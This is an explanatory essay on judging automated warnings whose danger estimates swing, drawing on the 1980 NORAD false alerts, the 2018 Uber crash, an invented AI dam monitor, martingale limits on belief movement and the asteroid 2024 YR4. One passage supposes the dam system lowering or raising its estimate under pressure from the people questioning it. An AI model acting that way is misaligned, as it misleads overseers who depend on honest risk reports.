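# How overseers should treat an automated report whose alarming estimate keeps changing

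## What does it mean when an alarming estimate keeps changing?

Automated warning systems estimate how likely some harm is and report it to people who must decide how to respond. Missile-warning networks, flood models and hospital monitors have done this for decades. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies, now do it too, and they can put a probability on almost any danger a user describes. The estimates change over time, as they should when the situation changes. Sometimes, though, an estimate rises and falls several times within minutes, and overseers must decide whether the swings make the warning more or less credible.

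An alarming estimate may keep changing because the system is following events closely, but broken instruments also produce swinging readings. An estimate that never changes can be faulty too, because the system may have stopped taking in data.

The reporter is the automated system that issues the warning, such as a network of sensors, a forecasting program or a language model. Its estimate is the probability it assigns to a stated danger at a given moment, and a revision is any change from one estimate to the next about the same event. The overseer is the person or team who receives the estimates and decides whether to act. The base rate is how often the danger occurs in comparable situations, without taking the report into account.

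A warning that keeps changing may still be true. Assuming that such a warning was probably false gave the right answer in June 1980 but would have given the wrong one in March 2018.

### The missile counts of June 1980

In 1980 the United States watched for missile attacks with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and with ground radars, which track the missile. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare the count from NORAD's computers with what those sensors were detecting.

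At about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June, the SAC display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, to 200 according to *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. In less than two minutes SAC had ordered its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.

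Six minutes after the first indication, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, this time intercontinental ones (ICBMs). At twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of the command posts, then upgraded it to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior people. Hart and Goldwater describe the upgrade as a way of ending the incident. But a conference at that level also triggers precautions, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

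Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. They gave three reasons: the sensors showed no missiles, the counts did not follow any sequence a real launch would produce, and the posts were receiving significantly different information about what should have been a single attack. For example, the counts included 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed, even though an ICBM takes about thirty minutes to arrive and none had appeared on any display until six minutes into the incident.

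The officers reached this verdict without knowing what had gone wrong. Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told the president in a note titled *Missile Warning Incident* that the Pentagon did not yet know what had triggered the display. To find out, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration again, and on 6 June the error returned. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft.

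Investigators traced the fault to an integrated circuit in the equipment that formatted NORAD's results as messages. To check that its lines to the other posts worked, NORAD continuously sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) explains that a field that should have read 000 became 002 or 200, and that the circuit cost 46 cents. Every count on 3 June consists of 2s and 0s, which fits this explanation. The 6 on the Pentagon's display does not obviously fit it, nor does a count of 9,000 that had flashed up in Maryland on 28 May. The Archive also notes that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again under test. NORAD later replaced the zero-filled warnings with ordinary test messages, according to *NORAD's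 Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

The officers also had past experience to go on. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which duty officers evaluated a detection that might have threatened North America. No attack followed any of them. An overseer can estimate a base rate from a record like this, though none in 147 does not make the rate zero. By the usual rule of thumb for an event that has not yet happened (divide three by the number of trials), the count alone cannot rule out a rate of about 2 per cent. NORAD's spokesmen put false data from computer and communications failures at two or three cases a year. So even before anyone looked at the numbers on it, a strange display was far more likely to come from a bad component than from a war.

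The Department of Defense memorandum explains that SAC sent crews to their aircraft even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the bombers would survive if the attack turned out to be real. Submarine-launched missiles might leave only a few minutes to escape, and starting an engine is easy to undo. The president's emergency command aircraft also taxied into position for take-off before a watch officer held it there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to the Defense Department. Hart and Goldwater thought SAC's response was prudent. SAC still tightened its rule afterwards, requiring its duty officer under most conditions to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

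### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own experimental driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes, second by second, how the software classified the pedestrian. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.) Radar detected her first, and after that the labels came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

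| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
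| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its label and its tracking history, meaning the positions at which the sensors had already detected it. The label carried an assumed goal, which for a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane was normally to travel along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software dropped the history. If the new label was "other", the object had no assumed goal either, so the software treated it as standing still. A person walking across a road is not in front of the car until the last moment, and only the series of positions shows that she soon will be. Each new label discarded that series, and the car treated her as "a brand new object", in the words of IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

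The car's software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber had built in a delay to keep the car from making violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version, which labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the crash was avoidable with the data the car had. It is weaker evidence about the effect of discarding the history, because the new version contained other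 changes and the old design had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, and it listed Uber's inadequate handling of safety risks among the contributing factors.

Uber's software produced labels and predicted paths, not a probability of collision. But whether a predicted path crosses the car's own is a crude estimate of danger, and this estimate went wrong while the label kept changing.

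An overseer who applied the lessons of 1980 too rigidly would have dismissed the detections of Herzberg on Mill Avenue. The labels changed in an order that no real object could follow, such as from car to bicycle, and radar and lidar gave different labels within half a second of each other. Such disorder and disagreement had rightly counted against the missile displays, but here there was a real woman in the road. The two cases differ in the sensors' own output. In 1980 the satellites and radars showed no missiles at any point. In Tempe the sensors detected something in the road 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked it until the car struck it, with only its classification in doubt.

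### Why an estimate might change

In a simpler, invented case, an AI system built around a language model monitors a dam. It reads the pressure gauges in the foundations, the seepage meters, the reservoir level and the inspectors' notes, and reports the chance that the dam will fail within a day. Over ten minutes it reports 5 per cent, then 40, 10, 55 and 20. A duty engineer has to decide whether to wake the town downstream.

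If one dam in 10,000 fails on a day when its reservoir is this full, even the lowest estimate in the series, 5 per cent, is 500 times the base rate. The five estimates differ widely, but all of them are alarming. The estimate rose by 15 percentage points from first to last, while its moves up and down add up to 145 points. Probability theory limits how much movement to expect from a sound reporter, but we can't tell from the total why the estimate moved, and there are at least six possible reasons.

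The innocent reason for an estimate to keep changing is new evidence. For example, a pressure gauge at a dam jumps, and the estimate rises to 40. An inspector then radios that a contractor has been testing pumps beside the gauge, and the estimate falls to 10. Later the seepage water turns cloudy, which can mean that it is carrying soil out of the dam, and the estimate rises to 55. A good engineer with the same evidence would also have raised and lowered their estimate.

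An estimate can also change because the system has reasoned further about the same evidence. Perhaps it reached 40 from the gauge alone, and only afterwards compared the reading with the reservoir level, which accounts for most of the pressure. Real systems work things out in steps, so a later figure may rest on more thought than an earlier one. An ideal reasoner would never revise for this reason, because it would draw every conclusion at once.

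An estimate can change at random, without new facts or further reasoning. A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so the same question about the same readings can produce 40 per cent one time and 10 per cent the next. If chance explains all the changes, the five figures are random draws from the same range of answers and their order means nothing. The engineer would then do better to look at their average, 26 per cent, than to give the final 20 per cent extra weight because it came last.

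A fault can occur anywhere between the dam and the engineer's screen, such as a loose cable on a gauge, an error in the program or a bad link to the control room. Engineers have tests to distinguish these faults from a real change in the world. It also matters where the fault is. In June 1980, the analysis was sound but its delivery was faulty. NORAD's own missile display never showed false data because it received the information by another route, according to the Department of Defense memorandum.

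The estimate may also change because the question has changed without notice. "Failure" may mean a breach that empties the reservoir in one estimate and a jammed spillway gate in another, or "within a day" may become "unless someone lowers the water". Both the 10 and the 55 could then be correct. The change would look like a revision on the screen, but the two figures would concern different events. Something similar happened in Tempe, where each new label changed the question from one about an object with a known past to one about an object with no known past.

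Finally, the estimate may change because of pressure from whoever is asking, even if their questions contain no facts about the dam. The mayor's office asks whether the system is sure, given what an evacuation costs, and the estimate drops to 10. A nervous night-shift worker asks whether it has considered the worst case, and the estimate rises to 55.

An estimate is unstable when it changes in ways that neither new evidence nor better reasoning explains. Instability can point to a problem with the reporter, and that problem can be connected to the danger itself. For example, shifting ground under a failing dam may snap the cable of the gauge measuring it. An engineer who finds the gauge dead knows the equipment has failed, and has perhaps also learned something about the dam's condition.

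### What "trust" can mean

When people ask whether they should still trust a warning that keeps changing, "trust" may refer to any of three beliefs. The first is that the latest number is right, so the dam has a 20 per cent chance of failing. The second is that the reporter is sound, so its estimates will deserve weight over many occasions. The third is that the dam is in real danger, which the engineer could believe even if the AI system had never existed. These beliefs usually strengthen or weaken together, which is presumably why people use one word for all three, but one can change without the others.

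Suppose, using made-up frequencies, that a series as erratic as this one appears on one safe day in 1,000, when equipment or software malfunctions. On days when a dam is failing, it appears one time in ten, because conditions change quickly and instruments break. The series is then 100 times as likely on a day when the dam is failing as on a safe day. The base rate of one in 10,000 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of about 1 to 100, or a chance of failure of roughly 1 per cent.

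The engineer should therefore reject the latest figure of 20 per cent, since the probability of failure is only 1 per cent. The engineer should also trust the reporting system less, because by far the most likely explanation is that the dam is safe and the system is malfunctioning. Even so, the engineer should consider a failure about a hundred times more likely than before the series began. Whether a 1 per cent chance justifies waking the town depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed one would do. The result depends heavily on how often wild series occur on safe days and how often they occur before failures. If those two frequencies were swapped, so that wild series were common on safe days and rare before failures, the same swings would be reassuring.

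In 1980, too, officials judged the estimate separately from the danger. Nobody at the command posts accepted the figure of 2,020 missiles. Brown wrote to Carter that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system", but he was confident that the warning system as a whole would still deliver accurate information in time. He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. In effect, he trusted the number and the computer less, but did not let that settle whether a future attack was real. Uber's software did not separate these judgements. When the label proved wrong or doubtful, the software also discarded the positions, which were the evidence of danger.

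Hart and Goldwater worried that people could make a similar mistake. They praised the controllers for recognising the false data, but they also noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards and asked whether the same controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. They feared that the staff might be so busy tracing the errors that the whole warning system would lose its effectiveness in the meantime. There is also a risk that people who correctly judge the early counts to be false will assume the next one is false too. The senators doubted that checklists could cover every such scenario, and left open whether training gave the controllers the right balance between following the list and using their judgement. The engineer at the dam could make the same mistake. A loose cable may fully explain the jump to 40, and the engineer may be right to feel relieved on finding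 it, but that doesn't show that the cable also caused the 55.

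## How much can a sound estimate move?

Before testing the cables, the engineer at the dam can check without any tools whether a system with nothing wrong with it could have produced the series 5, 40, 10, 55, 20. It could, but only rarely, and probability theory limits how often. The limit applies to a coherent reporter, meaning one whose present estimate always equals the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is.

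### Why the average revision is zero

Suppose the system estimates a 5 per cent chance that the dam will fail, and an inspector is about to look at the seepage water. Out of 1,000 days like this one, the dam would fail on 50. The water would be cloudy on 100 days, 40 of which end in failure, and clear on 900, 10 of which end in failure. A cloudy sample should therefore raise the estimate to 40 per cent, and a clear one should lower it to about 1.1 per cent. The average of these two figures, weighted by how often each occurs, is 5 per cent. It has to equal the original estimate because the sample only sorts the same 50 failures into two groups.

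Mathematicians call a series of this kind a martingale. Given everything known so far, the average next value equals the present one. *Martingales and risk neutral probability*, a set of lecture slides by Sheffield, applies the idea to the price of an asset and to the way a person revises an expectation as evidence arrives. A reporter that breaks the rule is not using all the information it has. If the dam system expected the inspection to bring its estimate to 20 per cent on average, it would already have grounds for reporting 20.

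A coherent reporter can still predict which way its next revision will probably go, but the average of its possible revisions, weighted by their likelihood, must be zero. In the example, the estimate falls nine times out of ten, but each fall is only about 4 percentage points and the occasional rise is 35, so they cancel out.

### An allowance for movement

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used this property to derive a limit on how much an estimate can swing. They define movement as the sum of the squared revisions, with probabilities written as fractions of 1, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the estimate. Uncertainty is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. They proved that, for a coherent reporter, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty over that period.

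The proof is short. Let p be the present estimate and q the next one. The fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (q² − p²) − (q − p).

The squared revision is

(q − p)² = (q² − p²) − 2p(q − p).

Both lines contain q² − p², and they differ only by a multiple of q − p. For a coherent reporter, q − p averages zero, so the two quantities have the same average. Their sums over many revisions also have the same average.

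The inspector's visit raises the estimate by 0.35 one time in ten and lowers it by about 0.039 the other nine times, so the average squared revision is 0.0136. Uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.0475 before the visit to 0.0339 after it.

Once the day is over, everyone knows whether the dam has failed, and no uncertainty remains. The total movement of an estimate from start to finish therefore averages exactly its initial uncertainty, and a series that stops earlier cannot average more than that. For an estimate that begins at 5 per cent, this limit is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475.

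The squares of the dam system's four revisions (0.35, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.35) add up to 0.5375, more than eleven times the allowance. The estimate finished at 20 per cent, where uncertainty is 0.16, so uncertainty was higher than at the start.

A coherent reporter can move more than its average on some days, but Markov's inequality limits how often. Because movement is never negative, a reporter that started from 5 per cent and moved by 0.5375 or more on over 9 per cent of days would average more than 0.0475, even if it never moved on any other day. So the chance of that much movement in a day is at most 0.0475 divided by 0.5375, or about 9 per cent. This limit holds whenever the engineer stopped counting, because movement only accumulates and the limit covers the whole day.

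The true figure is probably a good deal lower, because Markov's inequality allows for the worst conceivable pattern of evidence, and real evidence rarely follows that pattern. For estimates that start at 50 per cent, the inequality shows that a coherent reporter's movement exceeds 5 at most 5 per cent of the time. A longer proof in Augenblick and Rabin's paper lowers this threshold to about 2.07, and they suspect from numerical work that the real limit is near 1.31. When they simulated a reporter receiving a long run of ordinary noisy signals, the threshold was only about 0.65.

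The changes in the dam series add up to 145 percentage points. Squaring them first matters because the plain sum has no upper limit, even for a perfect reasoner, whose estimate can drift up and down in tiny steps for as long as tiny pieces of evidence keep arriving. A rise from 10 to 50 per cent adds 0.16 to movement if it happens in one jump, but only 0.004 if it happens in forty steps of one point. Because small steps add so little, one quiet series can't prove that a reporter moves its estimate too little, as Augenblick and Rabin show. A danger that becomes slightly more likely with every uneventful hour produces hardly any movement on the way to certainty. Overseers can detect a frozen estimate only over many series, when the outcomes are repeatedly ones the reporter had rated unlikely.

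Random noise adds movement for as long as the estimate is revised. If a program adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points to each figure it displays, each revision adds 0.02 to the movement on average (twice the variance of the error). After three revisions the noise alone has contributed 0.06, more than the entire 0.0475 that evidence could account for on average. Smaller errors have little effect. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, errors that kept most readings within about 5 points of the correct figure raised total movement by only 2 per cent.

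The ceiling also depends on the estimate being a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. If a system instead reports an expected quantity, such as the height of a flood or the number of missiles in the air, there is no limit on how much the estimate can move unless someone knows how uncertain the quantity was at the start. The officers of June 1980 could not have used this test on a display that went from 2 missiles to 200.

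### Two ways to misread the 9 per cent

The 9 per cent is the chance that a sound reporter produces such a series, not the chance that the reporter is sound. To work out the second, the engineer also needs to know how confident she was in the system beforehand and how often a defective system would swing this much. Suppose she was 95 per cent sure of the system, and a defective one would swing this much on half of all days. Using the full 9 per cent for a sound system, her confidence drops from 95 to about 77 per cent. It drops further if a sound system's true chance is well below that ceiling, as it probably is. She has good reason to run checks, though if the true chance is close to the ceiling, she is still more likely than not to find nothing broken.

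The other, more dangerous misreading is to conclude that the dam is probably safe because sound reporters seldom show this much movement. The ceiling covers all days together, safe and unsafe. Among 1,000 days that start at 5 per cent, a coherent reporter can show this much movement on no more than 88. But 50 of the 1,000 days end in failure, and all 50 could be among the 88. A sound system that starts at 5 per cent and correctly foresees a failure must bring its estimate close to 100 per cent, and doing so in a single jump contributes 0.90 to the movement. Large movements can therefore be normal before a failure even though they are rare overall.

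### Counting the swings

Movement counts all revisions together. The dam series stands out because its estimate rose, fell back and rose again, and a tighter limit applies to that pattern.

Of the 1,000 days that start with an estimate of 5 per cent, 50 end in failure. On some of the 1,000 days, the estimate reaches 40 per cent or more. Since the reporter is coherent and its probabilities match how often dams fail, at least 40 per cent of the days that reach that level must end in failure. More than 125 such days would include more than 50 failures, but only 50 occur. So the estimate reaches 40 per cent with probability at most 5/40, or 1/8.

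On some of those 125 days, the estimate then falls back to 10 per cent or below. By the same argument, the probability that it climbs from there to 40 per cent again is at most 10/40, or 1/4. The probability of both climbs is therefore at most 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32, about 3 per cent.

Zhou's *Unit 5*, a set of lecture notes on random processes, calls each climb from below a lower line to above an upper one an upcrossing. The limit of 1/32 ignores the chance that the estimate never falls back between the two climbs. For the estimate to drop from 40 to 10, the probability that the dam is safe must rise from 60 to 90, and by the same reasoning that happens at most two times in three. Including the fall lowers the limit to 1/48, about 2 per cent. *On upcrossing probabilities* gives the general form of this result, due to the mathematician Lester Dubins, for martingales that stay between fixed limits.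 The bound is sharp, meaning that some coherent reporter could attain it. Every further fall and climb between 10 and 40 divides the probability by at least six, so a coherent reporter will hardly ever change its mind five times.

These figures depend on where the engineer draws the lines, and she may be tempted to draw them where the reporter looks worst. Suppose she uses the exact turning points of the series she has just seen: up to 40, down to 10, up to 55, down to 20. Multiplying the four limits gives less than 1 per cent, but only because she has described the same path more closely. Almost any path looks improbable if described closely enough, even a flawless reporter's, just as any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is improbable. The 3 per cent has the same weakness, since the 10 and the 40 also came from the series. To make the test fair, she should fix the lines before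 she sees the estimates, perhaps at the levels where the town's emergency plan changes.

Picking which day to test after seeing the estimates makes the test similarly unreliable. A sound system that started every day of the year at 5 per cent could still produce up to 32 days with as much movement as this one. If overseers examine only the year's worst series, it will fail the test whether or not the system is sound. An engineer who wants to judge the system, rather than this one warning, also needs the series from ordinary days. Augenblick and Rabin apply their theorem to real forecasters in this way, pooling many series and comparing total movement with the total fall in uncertainty.

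### What the path adds to the latest estimate

Suppose two dams have coherent, well-calibrated systems that estimate the chance of failure. One has shown 20 per cent all morning, while the other has gone from 5 to 40, 10, 55 and back to 20. Both dams are now equally likely to fail. The second system's 20 per cent already reflects the evidence behind each rise and fall, so an engineer who also counts the earlier peaks is counting that evidence twice. For the same reason, she should not average the five figures or project a trend from the last two.

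If a reporter is coherent, its latest estimate already reflects everything overseers could learn about the danger from the earlier ones. Overseers can still use the pattern of changes to judge whether the reporter is coherent. If the pattern suggests that it isn't, the latest estimate no longer supersedes the earlier ones, which may contain information it lacks.

Suppose an event starts at even odds and a sensor gives a series of independent readings, each of which points the right way three times in four. A reporter that uses only the newest reading will always report either 75 or 25 per cent. Augenblick and Rabin point out that this reporter is perfectly calibrated: when it reports 75 per cent, the event happens 75 per cent of the time. An overseer who checked only its calibration would therefore find nothing wrong. But its estimate keeps flipping between the two values and never gets closer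 to certainty, so its total movement grows without limit.

That overseer could also do much better than the reporter. Suppose the first three reports are all 75 per cent. Each reading has multiplied the odds by three, so the odds are now 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent, but the reporter still gives 75. If the next reading points the other way, the reporter's estimate drops to 25, although the odds on all four readings are 9 to 1 in favour. Uber's software in Tempe had a related defect, because it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. When a reporter discards earlier readings, its older estimates are still evidence about the danger, and violent swings suggest that it may have this defect.

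### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

In early 2025, astronomers' published estimates of the chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth rose for weeks and then fell sharply within days, even though nothing had gone wrong. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024. Astronomers estimated at the time that it was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a local area. Automated systems soon identified a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

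The European Space Agency (ESA) put the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth at 1.2 per cent on 29 January and raised it to 1.8 per cent by 6 February. The estimate peaked on 18 February. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives the peak as 2.8 per cent. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives it as 3.1 per cent and describes that as the highest ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Both agencies roughly halved their figures the next day, and ESA's fell to 0.16 per cent by 21 February and 0.001 per cent by 25 February.

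From a few weeks of observations, astronomers can work out only a region of space where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. At first this region is enormous and the Earth takes up a tiny part of it. As new observations shrink the region, the Earth fills a larger share of it for as long as it remains inside, so the probability of impact rises, as ESA (2025) explained on its blog on the day of the peak. If the Earth ends up outside the region, the probability drops to almost zero.

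On 6 February, ESA had written that the figure would probably rise and then fall, if the asteroid behaved like earlier ones. This gave ESA no reason to raise its estimate in advance, because a small chance of a large fall can balance a large chance of a small rise. As a simplified example, suppose the region is a line 100 Earth-widths long, with every position equally likely, so that the chance of impact is 1 per cent. New observations then rule out a tenth of the line. The Earth is in the remaining part nine times in ten, and the chance of impact rises to 1/90, or 1.11 per cent. Otherwise, it falls to zero. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 1 per cent, the same as the old estimate.

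So astronomers could be 90 per cent confident that the figure would rise at the next step and 99 per cent confident that it would end at zero, while 1 per cent was still their best estimate. It would have been a mistake to read the rise as a trend. Commenting under the updates that ESA (2025) posted through the episode, one worried reader calculated that if the probability kept growing at the same monthly rate, it would pass 50 per cent by 2032.

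By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, the asteroid estimate moved little. ESA's published figures, which rose from 1.2 per cent to the peak and then fell to 0.001 per cent, give a movement of about 0.0005. An estimate that starts at 1.2 per cent has an allowance of about 0.012, so the rise and fall used roughly 4 per cent of it over nearly four weeks. Most of the allowance comes from the rare case in which the asteroid does hit and the estimate must climb to 100 per cent. The dam series used more than eleven times its allowance within ten minutes.

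Astronomers could also match each change to its cause, which the engineer at the dam cannot yet do. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, trace the fall in the impact estimate to observations from the second half of February. Most of these came from the largest telescopes on the ground, because the asteroid had become too faint for smaller ones. No new observations arrived between 9 and 15 February because the full moon made the sky too bright. If the estimate had swung during that week, astronomers would have had to look for the cause in their own calculations.

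The estimate for the Moon then rose and fell in the same way, but more slowly. As the region moved away from the Earth, NASA's estimate of the chance of a lunar impact rose from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent, and it had reached about 4 per cent when the asteroid faded from view. It stayed there until the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026. The telescope's observations ruled out that collision too, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

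### Thinking without new evidence

The asteroid's estimated orbit sometimes changed without a new photograph. In January astronomers used better software to remeasure some images from around the date of discovery, in which the asteroid had left a short streak. Micheli and colleagues describe this as a way to get more reliable error margins from existing images. A language model that reasons at length about the dam's gauges is doing something similar, and its estimate may move from 5 to 40 per cent without any new readings. One might object that such a model is not updating on evidence, so a theorem about evidence doesn't apply to it.

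The objection has force, because standard probability theory leaves no room for changing one's mind just by thinking. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. If the output depends on a coin tossed out of sight, only looking at the coin will help, but if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, calculation is enough. The second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. The ordinary rules of probability forbid it, because they require a reasoner to be at least as sure of every consequence of what it knows as it is of the knowledge itself, so anyone certain of arithmetic would have to be certain of every digit of π.

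Garrabrant and colleagues replace this impossible standard with one that a limited reasoner can meet. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at the probability it currently assigns. It meets the standard if no trader with a reasonably fast method of calculation can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited sum. They prove that a computer program can meet this standard, and several familiar rules follow from it.

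The reasoner's price for a statement must eventually settle, because if it kept dropping below 10 cents and climbing above 40, a trader could buy at the bottom and sell at the top, earning at least 30 cents each time. Another result, under the heading "No Expected Net Update", is a version of the martingale property. Over time, the reasoner's present probabilities come ever closer to the average of what it expects to believe later, even if all it does in between is think. If it can foresee that an hour's reflection will on average raise an estimate, it learns to raise the estimate now.

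Such a trader could easily have profited from the dam system. If the trader buys at 10 cents or below and sells at 40 or above, it pays 5 cents, sells at 40, pays 10 and sells at 55, for a profit of 80 cents. But one profitable run proves little, because the standard rules out only profits that grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their guarantees hold in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and they call the method "ultimately impractical". The method sets no maximum number of swings for one question on one night.

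The numerical limits still hold, in a different form. The proof that movement matches the fall in uncertainty requires only that revisions average zero, and revisions can do that whether they come from thought or observation. Suppose a sensible reasoner must judge whether each of many distant digits of π is a 7. It starts at 10 per cent for each digit. When it calculates the digit, it moves to 100 per cent about one time in ten and to 0 the rest of the time. The average squared revision is 0.09, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9, even though the reasoner has received no new evidence.

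So the 9 per cent and the 3 per cent can still serve as a standard for a model that revises its estimate by thinking alone, provided they describe its behaviour over many similar questions. The revisions of a reporter that handles evidence correctly must average zero, but those of a model that reasons in steps may not. The only way to find out is to compare the model's earlier and later figures over a large number of cases, as experimenters have begun to do with language models.

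Suppose the model always considers the reasons a dam might break before the reasons it might hold, and writes down a probability after each. Its figure will regularly rise and then fall, and anyone who has watched it a few times can predict the fall. If each figure were a considered estimate, the model would be incoherent. But the figures might be closer to working notes, like the running total of someone who has added up the debts and not yet the income. The difference matters a good deal, because an engineer who sees only a number on a screen can't tell whether the 40 and the 55 were conclusions or just figures the system happened to write down along the way.

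## Are forecasters who revise often more accurate?

People in a forecasting tournament enter each estimate deliberately and are scored on it, so their figures are conclusions rather than working notes. The largest study of how people revise their estimates is probably one based on a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for events around the world, such as a president leaving office by a certain date, and could change them until the question closed.

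Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed 515 participants who worked alone and had revised their estimates on at least ten questions. Half of the 481 questions stayed open for 81 days or longer. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is twice the square of the gap between 1 and the probability a person gave to the correct answer. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 2, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5.

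### How often and how far

The researchers separately measured how often people changed an estimate, how far they moved it each time, and how often they confirmed it by entering the same number again. Suppose someone enters 25 per cent, enters 25 again a week later, then moves to 45 and finally to 9. That person has given three different estimates, made one confirmation, and moved an average of 28 percentage points per change. The average participant gave two different estimates per question and moved 20 points at a time. The dam system gave five and moved 36 points at a time.

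The researchers randomly split each person's questions in half, then measured forecasting habits on one half and accuracy on the other. How often people made estimates and how far they moved them each predicted accuracy, with the other held constant. The predicted score for an average untrained participant was 0.36, where lower is better. It improved to 0.33 for someone who made 2.8 estimates per question and worsened to 0.39 for someone who made 1.1. Similarly, the predicted score was 0.33 with steps of 10 points and 0.39 with steps of 31 points. People who often confirmed their old estimate did slightly worse.

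People who revised often tended to take smaller steps, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.26), so all four combinations were common:

| Habit | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| small steps, often | 0.292 |
| large steps, often | 0.374 |
| small steps, seldom | 0.394 |
| large steps, seldom | 0.432 |

The dam system belongs in the second row, which is not the worst. But "often" here means more than 1.6 estimates over weeks or months, a much slower rate than five in ten minutes. The study's closest match to rapid revision is a separate group of 175 "superforecasters", the top 2 per cent of each season, who worked in teams. They gave 5.1 estimates per question and moved 11 points at a time. Among them, smaller revisions still went with better scores, but the link between frequency and overall accuracy was weaker and could have been due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues suggest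 that as revisions become more frequent, each extra one may help less, or even do harm.

### Did revising make them accurate?

Participants chose when to revise, and those who revised often also logged in more often, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness. Perhaps their reading made them accurate, and the revisions were a by-product of it.

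Frequent revisers' first estimates were no more accurate than other people's, which suggests that they weren't simply better forecasters. Their last estimates were much more accurate, and frequency of revision predicted the accuracy of the last estimate better than step size or confirmation did. Returning to a question therefore seems to have helped, presumably because people came back with new information.

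Some of this advantage came from adjusting for the time left. The researchers scored participants on every day after their first estimate, and an estimate counted until the participant changed it, so anyone who never returned was scored on an outdated figure. In 73 per cent of the questions, the deadline mattered and the event did not happen. Participants could do well on these just by lowering their estimates now and then as time ran out.

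People who revised in small steps had more accurate first estimates, so they had less to correct. When the researchers recalculated everyone's estimates with steps 30 per cent smaller, the final scores became up to 4 per cent worse. Making the steps 20 to 30 per cent larger improved the scores by about 0.3 per cent. An erratic forecaster who only made each revision smaller would therefore usually have lost accuracy.

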